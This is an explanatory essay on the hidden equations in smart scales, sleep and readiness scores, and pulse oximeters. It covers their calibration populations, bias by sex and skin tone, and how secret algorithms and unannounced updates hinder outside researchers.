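In a second test of the Body Pro 2, Withings used a jig of resistors and capacitors instead of people. The company pressed the jig against the scale's electrodes and took 30 readings in a row, which barely varied. This is good evidence that the scale measures impedance consistently, but it doesn't show whether the equation applied to those measurements is correct, since a wrong equation would also give consistent results.

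For the Body Scan, Withings used a better comparison. With a sports health centre near Paris, it scanned 80 people once by DXA and weighed each three times. It doesn't report their age, sex, ancestry or build. The main result is a correlation of 0.99 for fat mass. Withings' consumer post *Body Scan vs. DEXA scan* describes this as "99% reliability", while the version for American readers has "99% correlation" in its title, which is correct. Correlation measures whether two sets of numbers rise and fall together, so a scale that added exactly 5 kg of fat to everybody's reading could still have a perfect correlation.

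Apple tested its sleep-stage model on 166 people whose recordings it had kept out of development. About 4% of them, or half a dozen people, were Asian. The test was rather easy because the group was somewhat leaner than the development group and had moderate or severe sleep apnoea on 3% of nights, compared with 15% in the development group. Apple also tested the model on 236 patients having a sleep study as part of their medical care, and reported that it did worse on them.

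Makers of composite scores have less evidence to publish. Polar concedes in its white paper that no reference method exists for recovery, but argues that Nightly Recharge relies on accepted ways of measuring the heart and sleep. Oura documents some of the inputs to its readiness score but has no comprehensive test of the score itself. A score can mislead even when its inputs are measured accurately. If a short night also lowers heart rate variability, a score that counts both may penalise the wearer twice for the same short night.

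### Version history

Apple's sleep paper has an appendix that is close to a dated record of changes. In 2024, according to Apple, the watch began to detect sleep outside the user's set schedule, using training data that focused on shift workers and people who nap. In 2025 the company changed the sleep-stage model. The new version incorporates foundation models, which are large models that learn general patterns from a broad collection of data before being adapted to a particular task. It is better at detecting when someone is awake but lying still.

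The appendix gives enough detail to estimate how the update might have changed a user's sleep readings. On a typical night, the share of sleep that the watch correctly labelled as sleep fell from 97.9% to 96.8%, and the share of waking time it correctly labelled as awake rose from 75.0% to 78.9%. For someone who sleeps seven hours and lies awake for one, the old version would show about 7 hours 6 minutes of sleep and the new one about 6 hours 59 minutes. Anyone who wonders about the seven-minute drop can use the appendix to trace it to the update.

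The appendix also has gaps. Apple says it used data from the Apple Heart and Movement Study in the foundation models but doesn't describe that study's participants, so the careful account of the 858 people no longer covers everyone whose data shaped the algorithm. Apple also tested the new version on the same 166 people as in 2022, which makes the two versions easy to compare. However, a test group becomes less reliable as an independent check each time developers use its results to choose between versions, and Apple doesn't say how many versions it tried.

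Other makers say little about when they change their scores. Lifehacker's *How Fitbit's Readiness Score Works*, for example, mentions in passing that Fitbit now calculates the score "a bit differently". A user would need the date of the change to interpret an old graph, as with a body fat reading that drops overnight. The hypertension feature avoids this problem differently, because Apple locked the algorithm after development and it doesn't keep learning from new data.

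### Apple's readiness score and Health Age

Apple announced its first readiness score in September 2026, for two new watches, the Series 12 and the Ultra 4 (Apple, 2026). The score runs from 0 to 10 and comes with one of four recommendations: Recover, Pace Yourself, Ready or Go For It. It is based on recent activity, vital signs and the sleep score, and changes during the day as new data arrive. *Apple's new watches borrow one of Fitbit and Oura's smartest health features* (Keverenge, 2026) lists blood oxygen, breathing rate, resting heart rate and heart rate variability among the vital signs. The watch also highlights which factors are driving the day's score, which helps address the complaint that users can't tell why a composite score fell.

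Apple's announcement includes no formula or weights. Apple says it developed the readiness algorithm with its own exercise scientists and physicians, using data from the Apple Heart and Movement Study. *Pulse Oximetry Values from 33,080 Participants* (Shapiro, Stein and colleagues, 2022) had already analysed blood oxygen readings from more than 33,000 of the study's participants. Apple doesn't say how many participants' data it used to develop the algorithm, or which participants they were.

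The announcement also leaves out what the algorithm learned to predict. For sleep stages, a technician labeled every 30 seconds of the night, but readiness has no reference method. Apple's team could have fitted the score to how people said they felt or how well they exercised the next day, or agreed on weights that seemed reasonable. Each choice would give the score a different meaning. The announcement mentions a study of over 1,000 people from a range of demographic groups, but that study compared heart rate readings across brands of wearable, so it tested only one of the score's inputs.

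The lack of a stated target matters more because Apple claims so much for its readiness score. Apple presents readiness as the body's capacity to take on the day, whether that means a race or a day at work, and it's hard to see how one number could be accurate for both. Cult of Mac's *Are Apple Watch's new readiness and Health Age metrics scientific?* points out that Garmin confines its score to training and tells users to consider it together with how they feel.

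Health Age, which Apple announced at the same time for release later in the year, compares a user's measurements with their actual age. It can use resting heart rate, sleep, heart rate variability and VO2 max (the most oxygen the body can use during exercise), and users may add blood tests for cholesterol and long-term blood sugar. Apple describes the feature as "informed by the best available science" but names no study behind it. The meaning of the result depends on the calibration population. To tell a 45-year-old that their heart is like a 35-year-old's, the software needs normal values for 35-year-olds, which come from a particular group of people. Cult of Mac objects to Apple's promise to show "exactly" which factors add years, and users who don't know the comparison group can't judge this even roughly.

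Readiness depends on the sleep score, which depends on the sleep stages. Apple publishes detailed information about the sleep stages, partial information about the sleep score and little about readiness, the number meant to guide what people do. The table compares these products with Kyle's published equation.

| Product | Inputs | Formula | Calibration population | Tests | Version history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
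| Kyle's equation | Yes | Yes | 343 white adults in Geneva | Cross-validated against DXA | Fixed in print |
| Withings Body Pro 2 | Yes | No | No | 61 people, against a Tanita scale | No |
| Withings Body Scan | Partly | No | Only "millions" of data points | 80 people, against DXA | No |
| Apple sleep stages | Yes | No | 858 people, but not those behind the 2025 foundation models | 166 people and 236 patients | Yes, for 2022 to 2025 |
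| Apple readiness | Yes | No | Study named, people not described | Heart rate only | New in 2026 |
| Apple Health Age | Partly | No | No | No | New in 2026 |
| Fitbit readiness | Yes | Order of importance only | No | Little on the score itself | Little |
| WHOOP Recovery | Yes | One approximate weight | No | Little on the score itself | Little |
| Polar Nightly Recharge | Yes | Order of importance only | No | Rationale for the ingredients | Little |
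| Oura Readiness | Yes | No | No | Some ingredients | Little |
| Garmin Training Readiness | Yes | No | No | Little on the score itself | Little |

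## Whose bodies were the equations fitted to, and who is left out?

Withings doesn't say whose data it used to fit its equations. Some published equations come with more information about their calibration populations, and researchers have measured how inaccurate a few of these equations are and for whom.

### Right on average

Least squares, the usual way of fitting a regression, finds the multipliers that minimize the sum of the squared errors. If the equation includes a constant, the errors across the calibration population add up to zero, so overestimates of fat-free mass for some people balance underestimates for others. With a 1-or-0 term for sex, the errors also add up to zero among the men and among the women separately. They need not add up to zero within a group that has no term in the equation.

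Even where the errors cancel out across a group, they can be large for individuals. Kyle's equation has a standard error of 1.72 kg. If its errors follow a bell curve, the estimate is off by more than that for about one person in three, and by more than 3.4 kg for about one in twenty. For someone who weighs 70 kg, 3.4 kg is almost five percentage points of body fat.

*Development of bioelectrical impedance analysis prediction equations for body composition* (Sun, Chumlea and colleagues, 2003) gives the clearest example of error across a whole group. The study pooled data from five centres on 1,474 white and 355 black people, then fitted one equation for males and another for females, with no term for race in either. On average, the equations underestimated fat-free mass by 2.1 kg in black males and 1.6 kg in black females, and overestimated it by 0.4 kg in white males and 0.3 kg in white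 females. For an 80 kg black man, a 2.1 kg underestimate adds 2.6 percentage points to his estimated body fat.

The lopsidedness comes largely from the headcount. White participants outnumbered black participants by about four to one, so for the errors to cancel, the average error among black participants has to be roughly four times as large. (The reported figures are nearer five times, but they are rounded.)

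A developer who checked only overall accuracy could easily miss this, because correcting it would barely reduce the overall error. The typical error for males in the study, all races together, was 3.9 kg. If the males had the same racial mix as the whole sample, giving each race its own constant would remove both average errors but lower the typical error only to about 3.8 kg.

### What the multipliers absorb

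Kyle's multiplier of 0.518 combines the typical limb length, water content and conductivity of the people in Geneva, and nobody can separate these three properties using the number alone. Albert and Delano likewise complain that in regression equations generally, assumptions about fat-free mass are hidden in the coefficients for age, weight and sex.

The effect of limb length is the easiest of these to calculate. The 70 kg person from earlier is 170 cm tall and has a resistance of 500 ohms, of which 50 are in the trunk. If their arms and legs were 5% longer, at the same height, weight and limb thickness, the limbs' resistance would rise from 450 to 472.5 ohms and the total to 522.5. Height squared over resistance would fall from 57.8 to 55.3. With the reactance unchanged, Kyle's equation would give 1.3 kg less fat-free mass and raise body fat by 1.8 percentage points, even though the person's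 actual fat was the same.

This matters for groups as well as individuals, because ethnic groups differ in average limb length. They also differ in diet and environment, which affect body composition too.

Kyle's sample had 202 men and 141 women, with a body mass index between 17.0 and 33.8. For someone 170 cm tall, that is a weight between about 49 and 98 kg. A person of that height who weighs 110 kg can still use the equation, but the 2001 paper contains no evidence that the result will be accurate. Sun and colleagues used a sample five times the size, with a wider range of ages, 12 to 94, but it included only two racial categories.

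Albert and Delano found no bioimpedance study in which the researchers explained which characteristics they used to define sex. It was also generally unclear whether participants had reported their own sex or the researchers had assigned it.

### What "sex" stands for

Researchers commonly record the sex assigned at birth, which is usually based on external genitals. The word "sex" also covers chromosomes, internal organs and hormone balance, and these characteristics don't always match. When Kyle's equation adds 4.2 kg for a man, it relies on a link between the sex assigned at birth and average adult body composition.

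Hormones affect muscle and fat more directly than sex assigned at birth does. People who take gender-affirming hormones help to separate the two, because their hormone levels change while their sex assigned at birth stays the same. Albert and Delano conclude from studies of muscle and fat changes in this group that hormone status is a very significant variable, perhaps more so than the other things "sex" covers. They advise transgender, nonbinary and intersex owners who must choose between two settings to pick "male" if their testosterone is in the normal male range and "female" if it isn't.

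A scale that asks for gender may therefore work better for a trans man or trans woman on hormone therapy than one that asks for sex assigned at birth. For many nonbinary people, neither setting is an obvious match. Albert had taken some medical transition steps and put on a fair amount of muscle, and the reading fell by ten percentage points when Delano switched the profile from one picture to the other. Many intersex people face the same choice. Albert and Delano borrow the word "dysaffordance" for having to pretend to be something you're not in order to use a product.

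The advice about testosterone is sensible, but it is inferred from studies of bodies, and nobody has tested it on a scale. Hormone therapy in adulthood doesn't lengthen limbs, for example, and the multipliers depend on limb length too. Albert and Delano themselves expect the reading to be inaccurate and tell owners of any gender to follow the trend instead. With an equation like Kyle's, following the trend removes the effect of the sex term, because the 4.2 kg is a constant and drops out when last month's reading is subtracted from today's. But if the owner changes the setting partway through a transition, the graph will show an overnight jump of about six points that doesn't reflect any change in their body.

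Albert and Delano call the general problem algorithmic exclusion. A product can serve people badly because the development data left them out, or because the data didn't record what matters about them. Step counting may be an example of people being left out of the data, since Fitbit devices count less reliably when people walk slowly or softly, as many older and disabled people do.

Trans people may well be an example of the second. Albert and Delano argue that a sample of more than 5,000 would almost certainly include some, but the sample they cite comes from a paper on percentiles of fat and fat-free mass. Kyle's equation was fitted to 343 people. If one adult in 200 is transgender, there is about a four-in-five chance that those 343 included at least one trans person. But one or two people would barely change the coefficients, and because sex was recorded only as 1 or 0, no one could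 identify them afterwards to check how well the equation fitted them.

### Three remedies

Albert and Delano consider three ways a manufacturer could handle sex differently. The easiest is to remove it from the equation, since the company already has the data and only needs to rerun the regression without that variable. Everyone then gets the same equation.

Removing the sex term would make the equation less accurate, though. If Kyle's other coefficients stayed the same, the best single constant would add 2.5 kg to everyone's estimate, instead of 4.2 kg to men's alone. This would overestimate women's fat-free mass by 2.5 kg on average and underestimate men's by 1.7 kg. The error would be larger for women because Kyle measured fewer of them. In practice, a new regression would shrink both errors by changing the other coefficients, since height, weight and resistance also differ between men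 and women. Albert and Delano accept that users who are happy with a binary setting might resent losing accuracy for the sake of inclusion, but they also point out that a device this inaccurate may not have much accuracy to lose.

A third setting, "sex/gender neutral", could use the equation without sex, while "male" and "female" would work as before. Any loss of accuracy would then affect only people who chose the neutral setting, and some people would prefer a rougher number to a label that doesn't fit them. But the neutral equation would still come from data on people recorded as men and women, and its answer would usually fall between the other two. There is no reason to assume that nonbinary people's bodies fall between men's and women's. A nonbinary person who has never taken hormones might well get a more accurate figure from the "male" or "female" setting.

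Adding another gender button without a new equation would be worse than useless. Albert and Delano compare this to Facebook, which let users choose from many gender identities while its advertising system still sorted them as male or female.

They would most like to replace sex with direct measures of whatever it is standing in for. Users could answer questions, perhaps optional ones, about their body shape or hormone status. This remedy comes closest to the self-knowledge that Withings advertises, but it's also by far the most expensive. Nobody yet knows which questions would replace the sex term or how to ask them reliably, so researchers would have to recruit people with varied bodies, record their hormones and proportions, and scan each of them with a reference method. Owners would also be giving a scale company medical information that it doesn't currently have. Albert would be willing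 to do that if it made the number more accurate.

### Ethnicity or fatness?

Race and ethnicity are also proxy variables, but there is a real dispute about whether body fat equations need them.

Several studies suggest that the accuracy of general equations varies with ethnicity. *Are Ethnic and Gender Specific Equations Needed to Derive Fat Free Mass* tested equations on British children who had not reached puberty. The general equations underestimated fat in South Asian children and overestimated it in black African-Caribbean children, and adding terms for ethnicity and gender made the estimates more accurate. The error for black children was in the same direction as the one Sun and colleagues found. A 2008 review, *Is bioelectrical impedance accurate for use in large epidemiological studies?*, draws on an earlier literature survey in which most studies found a single general equation inaccurate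 across ethnic groups.

By contrast, Albert and Delano cite a 1997 study of African-American women by Ainsworth and colleagues, which found that grouping people by body fat mattered more than grouping them by race. An effect of body fat could easily be mistaken for an effect of ethnicity. Suppose an equation understates body fat by three points in people with more than 35% fat and is right for everyone else. If 60% of one ethnic group and 20% of another are above that line, their average errors will be 1.8 and 0.6 points. Adding an ethnicity term would seem to improve the equation even though ethnicity didn't cause the error. It would also make the readings wrong for leaner members of the first group, which had been correct before.

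To tell the explanations apart, researchers have to compare people from different groups who have the same amount of fat. Some of the difference may remain. Albert and Delano also cite a 1984 paper by Schutte and colleagues, which reported denser lean tissue in black than in white people. But even if an average difference is real, ethnicity could be a proxy for ancestry, diet, income or the effects of racism on where people live.

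The ethnic categories are also crude. *Body fat measurement by bioelectrical impedance and air displacement plethysmography*, which presents an equation for Mexican adults, describes a comparison of Chinese, Malay and Indian people in which, at the same body mass index, the Chinese participants had the least fat and the Indian participants the most. A scale with a single "Asian" option would average over that difference.

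Even equations whose calibration samples have the right population label may disagree. *Differences in calculated body fat percentage estimated from published equations* applied ten equations to young black and white South Africans. One reason for choosing an equation was that its calibration population included African participants. The results still differed significantly in both groups. The study compared them with the output of another impedance device, so it can't show which equation was most accurate.

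It would be easier to settle all this if the reference methods were free of the same problem. Underwater weighing and air displacement, which measures the volume of a person sitting in a sealed chamber, both give the density of the whole body. To get from there to fat, researchers usually assume that fat has a density of 0.9 kilograms per litre and fat-free mass 1.1. If f is the share of body weight that is fat, then

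1 / body density = f / 0.9 + (1 − f) / 1.1

A person with 20% fat whose fat-free mass has a density of 1.11 has a body density of about 1.061, which the formula converts to 16.8% fat. A 1% error in the assumed density of fat-free mass therefore lowers the estimate by more than three percentage points. A scale whose equation was fitted to such values would repeat the error, and testing the scale against the same method would not reveal it.

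DXA doesn't depend on this assumption, but Albert and Delano cite evidence that it significantly understates fat compared with CT scans. Sun and colleagues combined body density, a measurement of body water and DXA to assume less about what fat-free mass is made of. The only direct check is chemical analysis of dead bodies, and the results would strictly apply only to living people who resemble the people analysed.

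### Pulse oximeters

Pulse oximeters are the best-documented case of a device whose accuracy differs between groups. They estimate blood oxygen, usually with a clip on the finger, and many watches and rings have a similar feature.

Oxygen-rich blood absorbs less red light and slightly more infrared light than oxygen-poor blood. A pulse oximeter shines both through the skin. For each colour, it divides the part of the signal that pulses with the heartbeat by the steady part, then divides the red result by the infrared one to get a ratio, r. Skin pigment doesn't pulse, so in principle it dims both parts of the signal equally and cancels out.

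Because light scatters in tissue, simple physics can't convert r into an oxygen level, and manufacturers fit a curve instead. They do this with what ISO's *Medical electrical equipment* (2026), the international standard for oximeters, calls a controlled desaturation study. Healthy adults breathe air with less and less oxygen while researchers take samples of arterial blood, measure the oxygen in them with a laboratory analyser and record r at the same moments. A common textbook version of the curve is

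oxygen saturation = 110 − 25r

In the equation saturation = 110 − 25r, the 110 and the 25 are fitted coefficients, like Kyle's 0.518, and the volunteers are the calibration population. When r is 0.8, the saturation is 90%. If the effect of pigment doesn't quite cancel out and lowers r to 0.6 in a person with darker skin, the screen will show 95% instead of 90%.

In December 2020, Michael Sjoding and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison of oximeter readings with blood samples from hospital patients who were receiving extra oxygen. The Michigan group had 1,333 white and 276 black patients, with 10,789 pairs of measurements (Physician's Weekly, 2021). A second group, from several hospitals, had 7,342 white and 1,050 black patients. Among oximeter readings between 92% and 96%, which seem fairly safe, the Michigan blood samples showed a saturation below 88% in 12% of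 measurements from black patients and 4% from white patients. In the second group, the figures were 17% and 6%, according to a summary by the Alliance for Pandemic Preparedness (2020) that reports both sets of results.

(Albert and Delano write that oximeters underestimate oxygen in people with darker skin. They overestimate it, which is why staff can miss a patient who needs help.)

Sjoding's team had records of race, not measurements of skin colour, and hospital patients differ in other ways that affect the signal. Advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) concluded in 2022 that poor blood flow and other factors explain some of the gap. Laboratory tests can control for more of these factors. *Pulse oximeter performance and skin pigment* (2025) tested 34 oximeters in desaturation studies with healthy volunteers and measured their skin tone both with an instrument and by eye.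 Eleven of the 34 read higher, relative to blood samples, in people with dark skin than in people with light skin.

Errors in oxygen readings can also affect diagnoses. Sleep laboratories often count an interruption in breathing only if the patient's oxygen drops far enough. *Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients* (2026) reports on research at Mass General Brigham in which this scoring method counted roughly 20% fewer interruptions in black than in white participants. If a white patient scored 18 an hour, a black patient whose breathing stopped just as often might score 14, below the usual threshold of 15 for moderate sleep apnoea.

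The testing rules used to make a skin-tone difference very hard to find. In 2013, the FDA asked oximeter manufacturers to test at least ten people, two of them with dark skin, according to MedTech Dive. Suppose each person's average error varies around the group's by about 1.5 percentage points. The average for two people would then be uncertain by about a point, which could make it too imprecise to reveal a real difference of the same size. Sleep Review reports that only a quarter of the public summaries for oximeters cleared since 2013 mention testing on a range of skin tones.

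FDA's *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), a draft guidance, recommends at least 150 people and 3,000 paired measurements. At least a quarter of participants should come from each of three bands on the Monk Skin Tone scale, a chart of ten shades. That would put at least 38 people in the darkest band and shrink the same uncertainty to about a quarter of a point. The draft also recommends excluding from the test anyone who was in the study used to fit the curve. ISO's new edition, published in April 2026, calls for more participants with a wider range of skin tones and a lower overall error. Manufacturers must also work out how much the error varies with pigmentation.

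The 2025 study of 34 oximeters compared the old rules with the new ones as its researchers then expected them to look, using groups of 24 people:

| Rules | Oximeters that passed, out of 34 |
|---|---|
| ISO, 2017 | 28 |
| FDA, 2013 | 22 |
| ISO, as expected | 21 |
| FDA, as expected | 1 |

More devices passed with larger groups, so the last figure partly reflects the small samples. Eighteen devices could pass or fail depending on which volunteers the researchers included.

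The FDA's draft was still not final in the autumn of 2026. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) lists it among the agency's second-tier priorities for the coming year. The draft also excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, which the FDA doesn't review before sale, so a watch with one can reach customers without any of this testing.

### Heart rate is less clear

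Watches mostly use green light to measure pulse rate, and melanin, the pigment in skin, absorbs green light more strongly than red or infrared. Wesleyan University Magazine's *Skin Deep* describes how Peter Colvonen, a sleep researcher at UC San Diego, noticed that a consumer wearable produced higher error rates and gaps in data for some participants, all of them African American. Colvonen blames the choice of green light, which is cheap and works well during movement, and companies' habit of testing on whoever is available in Silicon Valley.

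In *Investigating Sources of Inaccuracy in Wearable Optical Heart Rate Sensors*, however, Bent and colleagues (2020) found no statistically significant difference in accuracy between skin tones, although accuracy varied between devices and fell when people moved. Albert and Delano take the skin-tone result as a sign that improved algorithms may have fixed an earlier problem. Raza, Venkatesh and Kvedar (2023) briefly reviewed the evidence in *Promoting racial equity in digital health* and concluded that optical readings may be less accurate in darker skin, depending on the conditions and the data used for testing. They add that some manufacturers already recommend their devices only for light skin or only at rest.

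Skin pigment should interfere less with pulse rate than with oxygen readings, because the software only has to detect when each beat arrives. Pigment weakens the signal but doesn't change the timing of the beats, so a watch with enough light to spare can still count them correctly, while one without may leave gaps, as Colvonen saw. An oxygen reading depends on the relative size of two signals, so a small distortion in either changes the result. The oximeter findings are therefore poor evidence about a watch's pulse rate, even though both devices use light.

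### What follows when the population is unknown

Of the 34 oximeters, 23 did not read higher in darker skin, although oximeters are well known for this bias. Even good evidence about a type of product can therefore mislead a buyer about a particular model. Outsiders have less evidence about most smart scales. They know only that the manufacturer hasn't described its calibration population. This doesn't prove that the scale is biased, but nobody outside the company knows how well the equation works for any group, including white men, unless the company has published test results for that group.

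In their account of algorithmic exclusion, Albert and Delano say that an algorithm's performance is unknown for people missing from the data, but also that it "likely" works less well for them. The evidence on body fat equations makes this a reasonable guess about equations in general, though a particular manufacturer may have avoided the problem.

They also assume that, unless proven otherwise, Withings' private work "mirrors the biases of the research at large", though they concede that no one can tell. Some evidence supports this assumption. The only participants whose ethnicity Withings gives are the 61 Caucasian adults in its clinic-scale test. The published paper *Quantification of whole-body and segmental skeletal muscle mass* fitted its equations for more elaborate, eight-electrode machines to a similar group of 136 Caucasian adults, though it then checked them on a multiethnic group.

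But a company doesn't have to copy the literature. A scale maker probably has to collect its own leg-to-leg data, and its sample could be more or less varied than the academic ones. Apple's sleep-stage volunteers were 21% Black, whereas Kyle's sample had no Black participants. The published equations also conflict with each other, so it's unclear which of them a secret equation would resemble.

The assumption works better as a rule about who has to produce evidence. Withings could test its scale on several groups and publish the average error for each, which its customers can't do. But customers can't use the assumption to correct their readings. The average error that Sun and colleagues found would overstate the body fat of a 70 kg black woman by 2.3 percentage points. She can't subtract that from her Withings reading, because the company's equation might have the same error, a larger one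 or none.

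## What can outside researchers not find out while the algorithm is secret?

A DXA scan would show a user how far off her scale's reading was on one day, but not why, or whether the scale would be wrong by the same amount for her mother. Albert and Delano write that nobody can thoroughly investigate a subject about which nothing is known. They cite Pasquale, who makes the stronger claim that we cannot "understand, or even investigate," such a subject.

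Albert and Delano were right to include the word "thoroughly", because two paragraphs later they cite a study that compared a Withings scale with a reference method and found large errors, and nothing suggests that those researchers had seen the equation. Internet search, one of Pasquale's main examples, has no reference method for the right order of results, so it is hard to judge whether Google ranks sites in good faith without knowing its method. Outsiders can at least measure a scale's error because body fat has a reference method, but they can't find out most of what they would want to know next while the equation is secret.

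### Where an error comes from

The imaginary woman in this example is again 170 cm tall, weighs 70 kg and has 30.7% body fat. Her resistance is 500 ohms, but the dry skin of her soles makes poor contact with the electrodes, so the scale measures 550. (Separate electrodes for current and voltage should largely cancel out contact resistance, but this example assumes that they don't on this scale.) Height squared over resistance falls from 57.8 to 52.5, Kyle's equation gives 2.7 kg less fat-free mass, and the screen shows 34.6% body fat, 3.9 percentage points too high.

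A second woman has the same height, weight, reactance and body fat, but her arms and legs are longer and thinner than those of the volunteers in Geneva. The scale correctly measures her resistance as 550 ohms. Limbs 5% longer and 5% smaller in cross-section would account for nearly all of the extra 50 ohms. She has 2.7 kg more fat-free mass than the equation calculates from her readings, so her screen also shows 34.6%. For a third woman with the same readings, 34.6% could be correct.

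| | True resistance | Resistance registered | True body fat | Screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poor foot contact | 500 ohms | 550 ohms | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| Unlike the calibration population | 550 ohms | 550 ohms | 30.7% | 34.6% |
| No error | 550 ohms | 550 ohms | 34.6% | 34.6% |

DXA scans would show that the scale is right about the third woman and wrong by 3.9 points about the other two. They wouldn't show that one of those two needs damp feet or better electrodes and the other needs a different equation. If the scale displayed its resistance reading, a researcher could find the source of the error without knowing the equation, by comparing that reading with one from a laboratory analyser connected to the same feet. Poor contact would be the likely cause if the readings differed, and the equation if they matched.

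Researchers who can see only the body-fat percentage can still trace some errors. If the reading varies between 31% and 35% when someone steps on the scale ten times, the equation probably isn't the cause, because foot contact changes from one weighing to the next. A steady error is harder to trace, because a circuit that adds 50 ohms every time can look the same as an equation that doesn't suit the person.

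When the algorithms in watches are secret, it is hard for outside researchers to tell why two devices give different readings. Devine, Schwartz and Hursh point out in *Technical, Regulatory, Economic, and Trust Issues Preventing Successful Integration of Sensors* (2022) that even raw data may not be equivalent between devices, because sensors differ in sensitivity and in how often they sample. Each company's algorithm then adds further differences. In *Use of Consumer Wearables in Health Research* (2023), Dobson, Stowell and colleagues describe looking for a device that could detect anxiety in young adults. They assessed 31 models from 10 brands in 2021 and judged that only two gave access to the heart data they needed. They found it hard to understand discrepancies between devices because the algorithms were undisclosed and kept changing.

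Secrecy about the algorithm greatly hinders anyone who wants to repair the device or predict when it will fail again, though it matters little to an owner who only wants to know whether to believe the reading.

### Whom to test, and how to correct the number

The volunteers in Kyle's paper were healthy, white and had a body mass index below 34, so a sceptic can start by testing people who are ill, not white or heavier. When the equation is private, the sceptic doesn't know which groups to test first. Two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and three builds make 120 combinations, and testing 20 people in each would take 2,400 scans, many of them on people for whom the scale works well.

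Researchers have to guess at what companies don't disclose. Sturrock, Moineddin and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of software and hardware version on Apple Watch activity measurement*, studied whether Apple's software updates changed the activity its watches recorded. They analysed men and women separately because the algorithms might be sex-specific, and didn't expect other demographic factors to matter. They also assumed that only the big yearly updates would affect the measurement. Both guesses are sensible, but Apple could easily have confirmed or corrected them.

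Outside researchers can best guess which groups a device measures badly when physics suggests a likely cause of error, as it did with skin pigment and oximeters. Otherwise, secrecy makes the search slower and more expensive, though with enough scans researchers would eventually find the groups the scale serves badly.

If researchers find an error in a device's results for a new group while the equation is secret, they can correct only the number on the screen. If the equation were published, they could use the group's resistance, height, weight and DXA results to rerun the regression and publish new multipliers.

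Researchers can sometimes recalibrate a scale's displayed fat-free mass without knowing its equation. If the equation simply adds terms for height squared over resistance, weight and sex, the resistance term is the only one whose value they don't already know. A regression of the DXA values on the displayed figure, weight and sex can then reweight every term, just as refitting the equation itself would. This doesn't work if the scale combines two hidden readings, such as resistance and reactance, because the researchers can't separate them once they are merged into one displayed figure.

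A research team with a scanner can correct its own results while the algorithm is secret, but the correction works only until the company changes the algorithm. Only the company can change what other owners see. A summary of Pasquale's book that accompanied an interview on the law blog Balkinization (2014) says that nobody can correct faulty data or defective models while they are hidden, which is true of the product but too strong for such a team.

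### Results that expire

JP Onnela, a biostatistician at Harvard, usually avoids consumer devices in research but was considering the Apple Watch for a study with a hospital's neurosurgery department. Hassan Dawood, a research fellow at Brigham and Women's Hospital, had been collecting heart rate variability data with one since December 2018. Dawood exported the daily figures on 5 September 2020 and again on 15 April 2021. The two files had 640 days in common, with data missing for only 18, and the figures for those days should have been identical.

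Onnela reported in Beiwe's *exporting the same data from a wearable twice* that the two exported files differed. The averages were close, at 52 and 55 milliseconds, but the variance was 1,240 in the first file and 572 in the second. The standard deviation, which measures how widely the daily values spread, was therefore about 35 milliseconds in the first and 24 in the second. The correlation between the files was 0.67. Those figures imply that the two values for the same day typically differed by about 26 milliseconds, roughly half the average.

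Onnela attributed the difference to changes in Apple's algorithms. According to an update in AppleInsider's *Apple Watch 'black box' algorithms unreliable for medical research* (2021), Apple later told The Verge, which had reported the story, that it doesn't apply such changes to past data. The company couldn't explain the mismatch but suggested that third-party export apps might cause problems, and Dawood had used one. If that app had started averaging each day's readings differently, it could have produced a similar pattern. Two exports made with Apple's own Health app would have helped to settle the matter. Even with both files and the statistics to compare them, Onnela couldn't establish whose software was responsible.

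Later accounts of the case have stated the claim with more certainty, a process Latour described in scientific writing. 9to5Mac's *Researchers say Apple Watch data could be unreliable for health studies* called it "just one informal example". In 2025, *Revisiting customized algorithms for research grade devices*, an editorial by Walch and Chee in a sleep journal, stated without qualification that Apple had changed its heart rate variability algorithm. The editorial cites The Verge but leaves out Apple's denial.

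Sturrock and colleagues provide firmer evidence that updates affect what a watch records. They used past data from a total of 253 Apple Watch owners in Canada to compare the seven days before each yearly software upgrade with the seven days after it. When owners moved from version 7 of the watch's software to version 8, their recorded exercise rose by 13%, or about five and a half minutes a day. There is little reason to think that installing an update makes people exercise more. As a check, the researchers compared the two weeks before the upgrade with each other and found no change.

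Recorded exercise fell by 8% after the move from software version 6 to 7 and by 9% after the move from 8 to 9. The 8% fall is weaker evidence because recorded exercise had risen by 10% between the two weeks before that upgrade, when the software hadn't changed. Neither the move from 5 to 6 nor buying a new watch made a detectable difference.

Sturrock and colleagues measured these jumps without seeing Apple's code, so they couldn't determine what Apple had changed or whether version 7 or version 8 was more accurate. Sturrock's participants installed each yearly upgrade within about a month of its release, on average, so researchers in other studies who compare one winter's exercise with the next could easily mistake new software for a change in habits.

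Such changes also mean that a test result may apply only to the software the device was running at the time. *Assessment of Wrist-Worn Activity Tracker Accuracy for Measuring Sedentary Behavior in Outpatients*, published in September 2026, tested the Fitbit Inspire 3 on heart patients and limits its findings to the firmware (the device's built-in software) of October 2022 to March 2023. Readers can't tell whether the result still holds for a watch bought in 2026. A 2015 review, *Systematic review of the validity and reliability of consumer-wearable activity trackers*, had already noted that a firmware update could change what earlier studies had confirmed.

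Researchers share some of the blame. Most heart rate studies didn't report which firmware they had used, according to *Guidelines for wrist-worn consumer wearable assessment of heart rate in biobehavioral research*, published in 2020, and *From Biosignals to Bedside*, a 2026 review, makes a similar complaint. A reader commenting under AppleInsider's article suggested that researchers ask participants not to install updates. This would help in a short study, but many wearables send their data to the company's servers for processing, as Devine and colleagues explain, and the company can change the calculation there without updating the watch.

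Companies could solve most of these problems by telling researchers when an algorithm changes, even if they keep the formula secret. In *Are you going to update my past data*, WHOOP told customers that a new sleep algorithm would start on 24 February 2025, that old nights would keep their old scores, and that trends might shift on that date. Researchers can then analyse the two periods separately. Oura goes further by letting research teams freeze a ring's firmware during a study, according to Walch and Chee, who add that the company gives months of notice before a major update.

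How much an unannounced algorithm change matters depends on how the data are used. Walch, a sleep researcher then at the University of Michigan, told The Verge that people interested in broad trends might reasonably keep using the watch, but that using it was riskier for a study that relied on daily heart rate variability.

### One name for several quantities

An update can also change what a number measures without changing its name. *Changes in Apple Health Export* (R-bloggers, 2021) describes a sudden rise in resting heart rate after the wearer installed version 7 of the watch's software. The release notes didn't mention a change. Before the update, the figure had been close to the lowest heart rate during sleep. According to a note at the bottom of a screen in the Health app, resting heart rate didn't include sleep, which probably accounts for the jump. Both numbers may be correct, but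 a doctor looking at the graph would see a rise in resting heart rate even though the wearer's heart hadn't changed.

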